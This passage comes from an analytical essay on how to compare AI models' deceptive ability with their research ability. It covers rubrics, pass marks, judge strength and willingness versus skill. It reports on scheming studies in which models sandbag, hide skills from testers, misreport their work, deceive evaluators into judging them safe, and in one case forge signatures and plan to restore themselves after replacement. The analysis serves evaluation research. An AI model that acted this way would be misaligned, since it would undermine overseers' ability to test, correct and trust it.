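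When demands cross like this, the order depends on the model. Suppose for simplicity that a model succeeds at a task whenever its ability reaches the demand on every scale. A model whose abilities exactly match the first column can deceive the inspector but is too weak at forming concepts to do the research. A model that matches the second column can do the research but is too weak at mind modelling to deceive the inspector. The same argument works for any two tasks whose demands cross, so no single order of their difficulty holds for every possible model.

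Two tasks' demands are more likely to cross as the number of scales grows. If a coin toss decided which task demanded more on each of 18 scales, one task would demand more on all of them in only about one in 131,000 pairs. Real demands often rise together, and many tasks tie at zero on some scales, so clear rankings are much more common than that. But adding a scale can make a ranked pair unranked, and it can never rank a pair whose demands already cross. For example, the current rubrics have no scale for keeping a false story consistent over months, and adding one would make it harder for any research task to rank above a long deception.

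### Why adding up the ratings does not settle the order

A tester could rank deception and research by adding up their ratings. In the table, research then comes out harder, by 20 points to 18. But if mind modelling counts double, deception comes out harder, by 22 to 21. Equal weighting is not neutral either, because the full set has five scales for knowledge and three for metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), but only one for mind modelling. A plain total therefore depends much more on knowledge than on understanding other people.

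Psychologists can estimate such weights from test results with the linear logistic test model, which treats an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of its demands. Zhou and colleagues point out that the weights can change if different subjects take the test. Weights estimated from AI models' results would then depend on which models were tested as well as on the tasks.

Adding also assumes that strength on one scale can make up for weakness on another. Sometimes it can, as when someone who can't see a friend's face recognises their voice. But an engineer who doesn't know what the inspector will check may gain little from knowing more about sensors. Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of averaging a model's expected success across the scales. The best, which gave somewhat more weight to the weakest scales than a plain average does, scored 0.76. The plain average scored 0.74, as did a method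 that penalised weakness still more heavily. These differences are too small to show how far one ability can make up for another.

A total also makes sense only if a level means the same thing on every scale, and it may not. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a well-known test of false beliefs may be level 4 for mind modelling. In the test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. Most five-year-olds get this right, but the rule of thumb implies that only one person in 1,000 should manage a level-4 task. A 4 for mind modelling may therefore be far less demanding than a 4 for formal science. The partial order avoids this problem because it compares levels only on the same scale.

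### Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for models

Human ratings can rank tasks for models only if roughly the same tasks are hard for both people and models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025). They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of more than 4,000 models per benchmark, with an item response model that used the same slope for every question. They checked whether this difficulty rose with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps in a solution.

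Most of the correlations were weak, and some were negative. The highest was 0.56, between difficulty and answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems. The next highest was 0.49, between difficulty and the number of reasoning steps on a set of school mathematics problems. But the correlation with the number of steps was −0.08 on the competition problems, and the correlation with answer length was −0.28 on a broad test of academic knowledge. Even on the science questions that experts had rated as easy, medium or hard, the correlation was only weakly positive.

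This seems to conflict with METR's finding that models do worse on software tasks that take people longer. The range of tasks may explain much of the difference. METR's tasks took people from a few seconds to many hours, whereas questions within a single school mathematics benchmark vary far less. Similarly, height predicts basketball skill well in the general population but poorly among professionals, nearly all of whom are tall. Many of the measures Kordi and colleagues used are also crude, such as answer length, which doesn't record how many people answered correctly.

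Even when tasks range widely in difficulty, people can find some of them easy for reasons that do not apply to models. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, is a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim across several websites. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. AI agents almost never completed the longest tasks, as human working time would predict, but they also failed many that people find easy. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of all tasks, so failure on an easy task is less surprising than it would be on a benchmark that agents mostly pass.

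The reasons the agents failed matter more for deception than how often they failed. The agents could operate the programs well enough, but they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, and guessed when they should have asked. The engineer has to do this kind of tracking whenever the inspector mentions something new, and a human rater who overlooked it would underestimate how hard her deception is for a model.

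### How far off expert estimates can be

Experts also misjudge how hard tasks are for people. For *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) worked with finance professionals to design 25 tasks in which a person or an AI agent builds a detailed financial spreadsheet. They expected the tasks to take 12.5 hours on average, but the ten that experts did took an average of 18.3 hours. Those ten included two of each of the five task types, so the gap was not caused by choosing harder types.

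| Type of spreadsheet | Difficulty rating (out of 10) | Expected hours | Actual hours | Experts' score | GPT-5.4's score | Claude Opus 4.6's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company merger | 7.6 | 12–16 | 18.5 | 75.3% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| Linked financial statements | 7.5 | 13–16 | 35 | 72.5% | 61.5% | 52.1% |
| Buyout funded by debt | 7.1 | 11–15 | 20 | 73.3% | 69.4% | 55.7% |
| Loan | 6.7 | 10–12 | 7 | 77.9% | 73.7% | 67.0% |
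| Value from future cash flows | 6.6 | 8–10 | 11 | 86.8% | 74.6% | 59.9% |

The linked statements took more than twice as long as expected, while the loan spreadsheets took less time than expected. The difficulty ratings separated the three slower types from the two faster ones but were poor at finer distinctions. Mergers were rated hardest, yet they took about half as long as the linked statements, and both AI models scored best on them. The experts and both AI models scored lowest on the linked statements. Each average comes from only two tasks, so the order of the scores could easily change in a larger sample.

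In other fields, the estimates were sometimes too high. For APEX-Agents, another benchmark of long tasks, Krumdick and colleagues list an estimated time of 1.8 hours per task and an actual time of 1.4 hours. A tester therefore can't correct expert estimates by multiplying them all by the same number.

Finance professionals build spreadsheets for a living and see how long they take, but hardly anyone gets such feedback on long deceptions. An investigator who estimates how hard it is to fool investigators is judging mostly from the people who got caught. Estimates for research also need care, because experts may best remember the projects that worked.

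### Which people to count

Success rates avoid guesswork, but they depend on which group is measured. Almost any adult can get away with lying to a stranger, but very few could deceive skilled investigators for years or produce a new result at the frontier of AI research. Among professional AI researchers, a much larger share could do the research, but the share who could keep up the deception might be no larger. The same research problem could therefore rank as harder than the deception among adults in general and easier among AI researchers. Google DeepMind's proposed pass mark, which rates an AI by the percentage of people it outperforms, also depends on which people are included in the comparison.

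Success rates also reflect who has had the chance to learn. People practise small lies from childhood, while frontier research usually takes years of education that most people never receive. If everyone had a doctorate in computer science, far more people could solve a given research problem, and its difficulty level would fall though the problem hadn't changed. A language model doesn't face the same barrier, since it can learn from textbooks in every field during training. Zhou and colleagues found that models' scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Many large models may therefore have knowledge that few people have because it takes years of schooling, so human success rates probably exaggerate how hard research is for models compared with deception.

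The rubrics have the same problem, because their levels follow the share of people who can do a task. They also can't distinguish among the hardest tasks. A graduate examination question and an unsolved research problem may both be rated 5+ for formal science, and a clever trick and a deception that lasts for years may both be rated 5+ for mind modelling. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the items now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. Success rates could hardly be used to calibrate it, because if the rule of thumb continued, about one person in a billion could solve a level-10 task.

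### Using ratings to choose fair tests

Human ratings are more useful for designing a comparison than for deciding its result. A tester could match the engineer's deception with an honest task, such as explaining to the inspector why the readings drift, that uses the same sensor records and engineering knowledge and takes about as much writing. If raters agreed that the two tasks differed only in mind modelling, and the model didn't refuse to lie, a difference in how well it did on them would be much easier to interpret than a difference between the deception and an unrelated mathematics problem.

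The ratings could also be tested against model performance. If the deception is rated at least as demanding as the honest task on every scale, models should do no better at it. If several models succeed more often at the deception, by a margin too large for chance, then the raters have misjudged a demand or the rubrics lack a scale that matters. A tester would have to correct such an error before using the same ratings to compare deception with harder research.

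## Why the choice of task can reverse the order

Careful matching can make a comparison between two tasks fair, but the result still covers only those two tasks. If models fool the sensor inspector more often than they explain the training failure, then one deception task is easier than one research task. Deception and research each include many tasks, from ones a weak model can do to ones no model can do. A sceptic can therefore accept every result as accurate and repeatable but deny that any of them ranks the two skills, because another tester could have picked a different pair of tasks and found the opposite order.

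### From a test score to a skill

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a capability as a hidden property of a system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. It is unclear whether deception is such a property. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests a check. If a set of questions measures one skill, models that do better on any one question should tend to do better on all the others. A tester could apply this to bluffing in games, faking test records and hiding a goal from a developer. If models that bluff well were no better than others at faking records, there would be no single deceptive skill to rank.

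Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is evidence of capability only if the tester has already assumed a theory of what capability is. They describe five such theories. The simplest equates capability with the average score. Item response models replace the average with a hidden ability. A third theory lists separate skills that a model either has or lacks, and the tester must say which skills each task requires and how they combine. A fourth lets some skills depend on others, and a fifth counts the time taken as well as the answer.

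Which task looks harder can depend on whether each task requires several skills or any one of them. Suppose that 60% of models have one skill, 60% have another, and having one makes the other no more or less likely. Then 36% of models can do a task that requires both skills, and 84% can do a task that requires either one. One tester might consider deception harder because a liar needs both insight into the victim and a good memory for the story, while a research problem can be solved by theory or by experiment. Another might consider research harder because it takes both ideas and careful experiments, while a liar can rely on either charm or planning.

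Jo and Wilson tested seven openly available models on eight language tasks and interpreted the same answers under four of the theories. Average scores and the item response model ranked the models in much the same order, so the choice of theory doesn't always matter. Comparisons between tasks were less stable. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm test, but the item response model estimated its ability to be lower on the sarcasm test because those questions were easier. The estimates of social reasoning, probably the skill in the study closest to deception, rose markedly when they added a separate skill for knowledge of the world. Without that skill, poor answers about films were counted as weak social reasoning.

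All these theories treat mistakes as random, so that they average out over many questions. Jo and Wilson point out that AI models' mistakes often don't average out, because a particular wording can push results consistently up or down. Most benchmarks use a single wording for each question, and the same few people write all the questions in a benchmark. If every scenario in a deception benchmark shared a style that lowered models' scores, deception would look hard however many scenarios there were.

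### What an arbitrary scale leaves intact

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, discusses an older objection to item response models. Stretching the ability scale unevenly doesn't change how well the model fits the data, as long as the order of abilities stays the same. For example, we can replace each capability C with exp(C). On Ho and colleagues' original scale, the step from GPT-4 (1.60) to o1 (2.28) is almost twice as large as the step from o1 to GPT-5 (2.65). On the stretched scale, the three models are at 4.95, 9.78 and 14.15, so the two steps are nearly equal.

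In the invented example, models reach 50% success at a capability of 2.13 for deception and 2.49 for research. Stretching the capability scale changes both numbers but leaves research above deception. A tester can therefore still say which task requires more ability, but can't meaningfully say that one is twice as hard as the other.

Hernández-Orallo proposes a scale with a true zero. His test asks models to continue sequences, and it measures difficulty in bits, based on how much information a reference model needs as a hint and how many steps it then takes to find the answer. Success among twelve other models fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79 over 51 puzzles using the best of three reference models and −0.53 over 32 puzzles using the weakest. Nobody has such a measure for lies, and one would be hard to construct because the difficulty of a lie depends partly on who hears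 it.

Switching to a different capability score threatens a ranking more than stretching one does, because two scores can put the same models in different orders. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports 15 correlations between an intelligence index and features of models' preferences. Fourteen kept their sign under all six other measures tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, repeated three findings on two other scales. Two held on both scales, but the third held on only one. A ranking of deception and research may well survive a change of scale, but a tester has to check whether it does.

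### Raising the pass mark

Most of the remaining reversals need no change of scale. The ability a model needs to reach a pass mark p is b + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a, where b is the difficulty and a the slope. Write L for ln(p / (1 − p)), and use the subscripts d and r for deception and research. The two skills need equal ability when

b_d + L / a_d = b_r + L / a_r

and solving for L gives

L = (b_r − b_d) / (1 / a_d − 1 / a_r)

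In the invented example, the difficulties differ by 0.361 and the reciprocals of the slopes by 0.216, so L is 0.361 / 0.216, or about 1.67. The corresponding success rate is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.67)), or about 84%.

| Pass mark | Ability needed for deception | Ability needed for research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.13 | 2.49 |
| 80% | 2.98 | 3.05 |
| 90% | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| 99% | 4.97 | 4.34 |

Research becomes easier than deception above the crossing point because success at research rises more steeply with ability. If the research curve had been the shallower of the two, the curves would have crossed below 50%, and deception would have been easier at every pass mark above that crossing.

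Exam designers have a strict standard called invariant item ordering. *A One-Parameter Diagnostic Classification Model with Familiar Measurement Properties* (2023) explains that, under this standard, one question is harder than another only if it is harder for every test-taker. The paper gives an example that fails the standard, in which one question is harder than another for people who lack the relevant skill but easier for people who have it. The invented benchmarks also fail, because models with a capability below 3.16 succeed more often at deception and models above it succeed more often at research. GPT-5 is at 2.65, so a tester with no stronger model would find deception easier for every model tested and might never suspect that the order reverses.

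The crossing point is also hard to locate. If GPT-4 had solved 15% of the research problems instead of 10%, the curves would cross at 93%, and deception would still be easier at a pass mark of 90%.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) shows how much the pass mark can affect a ranking, though it ranks AI models instead of skills. An attempt at a task passes if it scores at least 0.75. *Claw-Eval* recalculated the ranking with other pass marks and compared each result with the original, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation stayed at 0.89 or above for pass marks between 0.70 and 0.80, but fell to 0.74 at a pass mark of 0.90, which means that roughly one pair of models in eight switched order.

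### One success in twenty, or twenty in twenty

Suppose a deceiver gets past each check 80% of the time, and a researcher solves a problem in 10% of attempts. On a single attempt, deception is far easier. But if the deceiver has to pass 20 independent checks, its chance of passing them all is 0.8^20, or 1.2%. A researcher that needs only one success in 20 independent attempts has the 88% chance worked out earlier.

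A deceiver must pass each check 96.6% of the time to have an even chance of passing all 20. A researcher who needs only one success in 20 attempts has an even chance with a success rate of 3.4% per attempt. On the invented curves, this deception requires a capability of 4.20, while this research requires 1.14, which is below GPT-4's level. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues measured, models would take more than five years to get from the lower level to the higher one.

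Swapping the scoring rules reverses the order again. A fraudster who writes to 20 strangers may need only one to believe him, while a proof with 20 steps may be worthless unless every step is right. Under these rules, deception requires a capability of 0.05 and research requires 3.84.

These calculations assume that the outcome of each check or attempt is independent of the others. If the same inspector asks the same question 20 times and judges the same answer the same way each time, a model with an 80% chance of passing one check also has an 80% chance of passing all 20. A 10% success rate at research could likewise mean that the model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others. Twenty attempts at a randomly chosen problem would then produce at least one success 10% of the time instead of 88%. When outcomes are completely dependent, the scoring rule makes no difference,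 and deception is easier, with a success rate of 80% compared with 10% for research.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), AI agents attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of attempts. If every task had the same 58% chance, it would pass all 20 attempts on about one task in 50,000. It actually did so on 47% of tasks, because it almost always passes some tasks and often fails others. Testers should therefore measure repeated success directly rather than calculate it from an average. The choice of measure also reversed the order of two models. Kimi-K3 led at succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (94% of tasks), but it succeeded every time on only 18%, while Claude Opus 5 led on that measure with 48%.

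Consistency on one kind of task is also a poor guide to consistency on another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, found that GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on one group of tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 on another. In deception, successive checks also affect one another, because a slip can leave lasting suspicion and a run of successes may build trust.

Repeated attempts help with research only if failures use few resources, do little harm and are easy to recognise. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model is right in 10% of attempts, the reviewer will accept 10 correct answers and about 4.5 wrong ones per hundred attempts, so 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right in only 1% of attempts, that share rises to 83%. When nobody can tell right answers from wrong ones, as sometimes happens in conceptual research, choosing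 among 20 attempts is no better than making one. A single attempt can also take a month of computing time, and a wrong result that ends up in a safety system might do as much damage as a lie.

A tester also has to decide whether to count lies or successful lies. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied language models playing Among Us, a game in which impostors hide among a crew. The number of deceptive statements of each type did not by itself determine who won. Deceptive statements were also hard to identify, and human coders agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

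In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models work through 14 linked consulting tasks for a supervisor, which was another language model. A separate model then read the record and marked deception. DeepSeek V3-0324 had the highest deception rate of the eleven models, at 79% of interactions, but its supervisor came to distrust it strongly. It might therefore rank near the bottom if models were ranked by how well they kept the supervisor fooled. The low trust is only indirect evidence that its deception failed, since poor work could also have caused it.

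### A stronger or weaker judge

On the Elo scale that Engels and colleagues used for Mafia, the same deceiver wins 91% of the time against a judge rated 400 points below it and 9% of the time against a judge rated 400 points above it. The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so the difficulty of deception is undefined until the tester chooses an opponent.

The invented deception benchmark used one fixed opponent. A judge only 100 points stronger would cut a deceiver's success rate from 50% to 36%. If the slope stayed the same, deception would then need a capability of about 2.48, almost the same as the 2.49 that research needs. With a judge 400 points weaker, deception would need only 0.70, but with one 400 points stronger it would need 3.55, making it harder than research.

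*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) also studied Mafia, but rated deception as better when GPT-4-Turbo identified fewer of the Mafia players from a transcript. Using the same detector throughout allows a fair comparison of deceivers, but a more perceptive detector would make every deceiver in the study look less skilled.

The difficulty of deception also depends on the tools each side has. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that two players of a lying game should each win half the time if both or neither have a lie detector, but not if only one does. Access to a model's written reasoning or activity logs could give a judge a similar advantage. A deception test against an unaided judge may therefore greatly underestimate how hard it is to fool a developer who has that access.

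Research problems don't change in response to attempts to solve them, so their difficulty depends less on who else is involved. But originality also depends on what others have already published. Reproducing a published result doesn't count as new, and the problems that remain are often harder. A benchmark that keeps the same problems for years will gradually stop measuring frontier research.

### Single lies and lasting ones

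Deception can mean giving a single false answer or maintaining a false story for months, and research can mean running a routine experiment or producing an original result. All four tasks are reasonable tests of their skill, and pairing each deception task with each research task gives four comparisons. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that a 50% success rate requires a capability of 1.2 for the false answer, 2.0 for the routine experiment, 3.0 for the false story and 3.6 for the original result.

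| | Routine experiment (2.0) | Original result (3.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Single lie (1.2) | Deception easier | Deception easier |
| Lasting lie (3.0) | Research easier | Deception easier |

Deception is easier than research in three of the comparisons, but research is easier when the lasting lie is compared with the routine experiment. If the lasting lie took 4.0 instead of 3.0, research would be easier in both comparisons in the bottom row.

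A tester does not need to run all four comparisons to find out whether the order holds. A lasting lie is presumably harder than a single lie, and an original result harder than a routine experiment. Leaving ties aside, that allows six orders of the four tasks, and in only two of them is the same skill easier in all four comparisons. Deception is always easier if the lasting lie is easier than the routine experiment, and research is always easier if the original result is easier than the single lie. Finding that a single lie is easier than an original result is almost no evidence about the skills in general.

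Some evidence suggests that short tests are a poor guide to longer ones. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, GPT-4o deceived in 64% of interactions, compared with 29% on a benchmark of isolated scenarios. These figures measure how often the model deceived, not how well, and the tests differ in more than length. Another result is more relevant to difficulty. A model that judged each interaction using the whole history found 7.1% more deception than one that saw only the step after each event. A lie kept up over time gives an attentive judge more material to compare.

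Deception tasks also differ in ways unrelated to length. *SocialGym* (2026) had ten models play 18 games and calculated separate Elo ratings for each type of game. In games where every player has complete information, GPT-4o was 65 points ahead of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which corresponds to winning about 59% of the time. In games with hidden roles, where some players must conceal who they are, the lead grew to 258 points, or about 82%. In another group of games, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 came second and the 12-billion-parameter version came last. A tester who used only that group to measure social skill would find little relation between skill and model size.

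### Choosing framings from a decision

The sceptic has a serious case only if the order reverses among framings that somebody has good reason to use, because some choice of tasks will reverse the order of almost any two skills. Beating a perfect player at noughts and crosses is impossible and beating a small child at chess is easy, but nobody concludes that the two games can't be ranked, since chess is harder when the opponents are comparable and the standard of play is the same. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) illustrates how few rankings would remain if every framing counted. If a tester refuses to trust the order of the questions, their weights or the number of near-duplicates, only a set of answers that is all right or all wrong keeps its place however the test is scored.

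A decision that depends on the comparison can give a reason to choose particular tasks. Suppose a developer is considering whether to let a model run experiments for a month with little supervision. The relevant research is the work the model would do, and the relevant deception is hiding something in the experiment's records for the whole month from the monitoring system the developer would really use. A game of Mafia and an Olympiad problem would be poor substitutes for these tasks. Jo and Wilson discuss a similar view, that tests should above all predict what happens in use. They agree with the aim but think an explicit theory of capability is still needed to explain what a test predicts.

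The decision does not always determine the pass mark. A schemer that loses everything if it is caught may want a 99% chance of success before it tries, so someone asking when a cautious schemer would act should use a high pass mark. A developer would be alarmed by a model with a 10% chance of deceiving it undetected, so someone arguing that a model is incapable of scheming should use a low one. On the invented curves, one attempt at deception requires a capability of 4.97 at the 99% mark and 0.76 at the 10% mark.

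Publishing the whole curve lets readers apply their own pass mark and see changes that a single number would hide. *CurveShift* (2026) separates a general rise in agents' success from a change in the shape of their success curve. After accounting for the general rise, it found extra improvement on hard tasks that multiplied the odds of success by about 1.5. If newer models improve unevenly in this way, the point where the deception and research curves cross could move from one generation to the next.

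Testers should also publish the results of repeated attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that success in every observed attempt does not prove that the true success rate is 100%. A deceiver that passes all 20 independent checks might have a true success rate as low as 86%, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval. At that rate, it would pass all of the next 20 checks only 5% of the time.

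### A test for a robust order

These replies lead to a formal test. Let F be the set of framings that a tester considers reasonable, each specifying the tasks, opponent, scoring rule, number of attempts and pass mark. For a framing f in F, let θ_d(f) and θ_r(f) be the abilities needed for deception and research, and let

g(f) = θ_r(f) − θ_d(f)

A positive g means that research is harder. Each estimate has a margin of error, m(f). Then

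- research is robustly harder if g(f) − m(f) > 0 for every f in F;
- deception is robustly harder if g(f) + m(f) < 0 for every f in F;
- otherwise, the tester should not claim an order.

The table applies this to the invented benchmarks, without margins of error. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures, and the rows with 20 attempts are based on the assumption that the attempts are independent.

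| Framing | Deception | Research | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, 50% pass mark | 2.13 | 2.49 | +0.36 |
| One attempt, 80% pass mark | 2.98 | 3.05 | +0.06 |
| One attempt, 90% pass mark | 3.49 | 3.37 | −0.11 |
| One attempt, 50% pass mark, judge 400 points stronger | 3.55 | 2.49 | −1.07 |
| All 20 lies succeed, one research attempt in 20 succeeds, 50% pass mark | 4.20 | 1.14 | −3.06 |
| One lie in 20 succeeds, all 20 research attempts succeed, 50% pass mark | 0.05 | 3.84 | +3.78 |

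If F includes all six framings, there is no robust order. If it includes only single attempts against the original judge, with pass marks from 50% to 80%, research is harder at every pass mark in that range. Checking the two ends is enough, because g is linear in L. But the order at 80% would reverse if GPT-5 had solved 63% of the research problems instead of 60%, and with 200 problems the standard error of that score alone is about 3.5 percentage points.

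The answer is clearer for the developer considering a month of unsupervised experiments. Suppose the model's deception has to pass 20 checks and its research needs one success in 20 attempts. Let F include judges from 400 points weaker to 400 points stronger than the original, and pass marks for either skill from 10% to 90%. The framing most favourable to deception has the weakest judge, a pass mark of 10% for deception, and a pass mark of 90% for research. Even then, deception takes a capability of 2.00 and research takes 1.64, and research is easier by a larger margin in every other framing in F.

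That order holds only if the attempts are independent. If every check repeats the result of the first check, and every research attempt repeats the result of the first attempt, reaching the 10% and 90% pass marks against the original judge requires capabilities of 0.76 and 3.37, and deception is much easier than research. Before relying on either order, the developer would need to measure how often a model that passes one check passes the next, and how often a model that fails at a problem solves it on another try.

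## Whether deception tests measure ability or willingness

The calculations so far treat a model's score as the best it can do. This is usually reasonable for research, because developers train models to solve research problems, and a model that can solve one normally will. It is much less reasonable for deception, because developers train models not to deceive. A model that fails to fool the sensor inspector may be unable or unwilling to, or may be hiding the skill from the tester.

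It helps to split the score into two parts:

score = w × s

The deception score is w × s, where w is the share of trials in which the model tries to deceive and s is the share of those tries that succeed. In the invented benchmark, lowering GPT-5's deception score from 70% to 50% was enough to reverse the ranking. Refusing in two out of seven trials would cause that drop with no loss of skill.

### What each explanation predicts

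A single low score fits all three explanations. To tell them apart, a tester has to change something and see how the score responds.

| What the tester changes | If the model is unwilling | If it is unable | If it is hiding the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells it firmly to deceive | More attempts, or more open refusals | More attempts, most of which fail | Attempts that fail on purpose |
| Explains how to do it | Little change | More success | Little change |
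| Offers a reward for deceiving | More attempts if the reward outweighs its training | Little change in success | Depends on what it expects the tester to do with the result |
| Fine-tunes it briefly on easy lies | Much more success at hard lies | Little more success at hard lies | Much more success, unless it also resists the training |

The fine-tuning uses easy lies because they teach almost no skill. If training on a few hundred trivial lies makes a model much better at deceiving an inspector, the model probably had the skill already.

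When a model scores low on a deception test, concealment is the hardest explanation to rule out. A model that hides its deceptive skill has deceived the tester, but its performance is scored as a failure. A model can also deliberately underperform at research, which would make research look harder than it is. Underperforming convincingly takes some skill, so this is a more serious worry for strong models than for weak ones.

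### Stronger and weaker goals

Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares successive models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on the same tests under different instructions. Some prompts give the model a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, and add that nothing else matters (a strong nudge), while others only state the goal (no nudge). In one test, a model can answer questions badly to avoid having knowledge removed, and a version of that test gives the model no goal at all.

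More capable models schemed more on average, with and without the strong nudge. But the results varied widely, and several newer models schemed significantly less than older ones on some tasks and significantly more on others.

The most informative comparison is between an early version of Claude Opus 4 and the one Anthropic released. Across seven tasks, the released version schemed about half as often when it had no nudge or no goal. With a strong nudge, scheming fell on four tasks and rose on three, and the difference was not significant. The simplest explanation is that further training made the model less willing to scheme but no less able, though this is a guess because Apollo Research did not know how Anthropic had trained it. Using the results without a nudge to measure ability would suggest that the model had lost about half its skill.

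The strong nudge doesn't isolate ability either. Apollo Research originally hoped the nudge would override a model's own inclinations, but now doubts that a model scoring 0.7 is necessarily more capable than one scoring 0.3, because a difference in willingness could explain the whole gap. Apollo still takes any score above zero as proof that a model can work out that scheming would be useful. It considers only the version with no goal a clean measure, and that version measures propensity.

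These scores also count attempts, whether or not they would work. In the most extreme run, the early Opus 4 forged a legal commitment with fake signatures and wrote a script to restore its preferred settings after it was replaced. It scheduled the script incorrectly, and Apollo Research thinks the plan would probably have failed even in this simplified environment.

### Advice on how to deceive

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) try to separate willingness from ability by varying how much help a model gets. Each of their 400 scenarios gives an AI agent an ordinary task it can complete honestly. Some versions add a long-term goal, such as becoming hard to replace, and some add hints about how to pursue it. They use the versions without hints to measure willingness and those with hints to measure ability.

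With no goal, hint or pressure, the five models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Adding a goal raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in the four models with reported figures. Hints affected the models very differently. OpenAI's o1 schemed in 74% of runs with a goal alone, 71% with a light hint and 98% with detailed advice. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 76%, 63% and 69%.

Ruan and colleagues conclude that o1 needed help turning its goal into a plan, while Claude's training held it back. The drop in Claude's rate after a light hint fits this interpretation, since a hint can make the wrongdoing more obvious. But detailed advice supplies part of the skill the test is meant to measure. o1's result shows that it can carry out somebody else's plan, which is easier than devising one. A comparison with research would be fair only if the research problems came with equally detailed advice.

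The rates are probably too high. The researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed, and a run could count as scheming because of the model's reasoning alone. They also relied on an automated monitor, which they checked against human judgements. It had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision (the share of flagged runs that were scheming) and 100% recall (the share of scheming runs that it flagged). Those figures can occur together only if the monitor flagged every run in the sample, so the check provides no evidence that it can recognise a run without scheming.

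Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, comes closer to measuring success. It uses two games. In the first, the deceiver plays a restaurant consultant advising a tourist who wants authentic food, and the consultant earns a 20% commission for sending the tourist to a commercialised restaurant. In the second, the deceiver plays a misaligned AI system that has to convince an evaluator it is safe. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each played the deceiver against a model from another family, with and without an instruction to deceive.

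With the instruction, most of the models succeeded almost every time. Without it, all four still chose to deceive the evaluator in every round, and all but Llama always succeeded. Llama's lower success may reflect a different opponent, because Pham paired it with GPT-4o as the evaluator and paired the other three with Llama.

In the restaurant game, when the tourist was wary and remembered earlier advice, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama schemed in at most half of the trials without being instructed to, but at least 95% of those attempts succeeded. A model that schemes in 30% of trials and succeeds in 97% of those attempts has an overall success rate of 29%, which could easily be mistaken for a lack of skill.

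The 97% success rate could also be misleading, because a model may try only when the lie is likely to work. If it were forced to try every time, its success rate could be anywhere from 29%, if it would have failed in every trial it passed up, to 99%, if it would have succeeded in all of them. GPT-4o may have been selective in this way, since it did less well with a wary tourist when Pham instructed it to scheme every time.

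Even the version without an instruction is a poor measure of what models do by themselves. The evaluator game's prompt tells the model that insecure code has made it misaligned, lists the rewards for each outcome, and offers a choice between confessing and deceiving.

### When more capable models deceive less

These studies mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, files and tools, but one adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between aims. The tasks include reporting what a tool did, writing and testing code, and keeping an accurate record over a long project. Another model judged whether the tested model had misrepresented the facts, and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 100.

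The table gives deception rates for five of the models, first without the added inducement and then with it.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% → 67% | 13% → 28% | 55% → 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% → 36% | 20% → 64% | 58% → 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% → 37% | 2% → 32% | 2% → 48% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24% → 81% | 4% → 22% | 22% → 99% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% → 55% | 5% → 40% | 3% → 100% |

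Grok 4.5 deceived in about 3% of long projects without an inducement and in nearly all of them with one. The facts and tools were the same in both cases, so the low rate cannot be due to a lack of ability.

Adding inducements can reduce deception. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 an incentive and then added the other three conditions one by one, its deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, while open refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Refusals explain only part of the drop, because deception also fell from 77% to 45% among runs in which the model didn't refuse. The combination may have made the dishonesty too obvious. A tester who used all four conditions to bring out deceptive skill would have recorded a lower score than one who used only the incentive.

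The relation between capability and deception also depended on the task. Xu and colleagues compared induced deception with scores on capability benchmarks with similar tasks. More capable models generally deceived less in tool use but tended to deceive slightly more in coding. On long projects, most models deceived so often that the test could hardly distinguish them.

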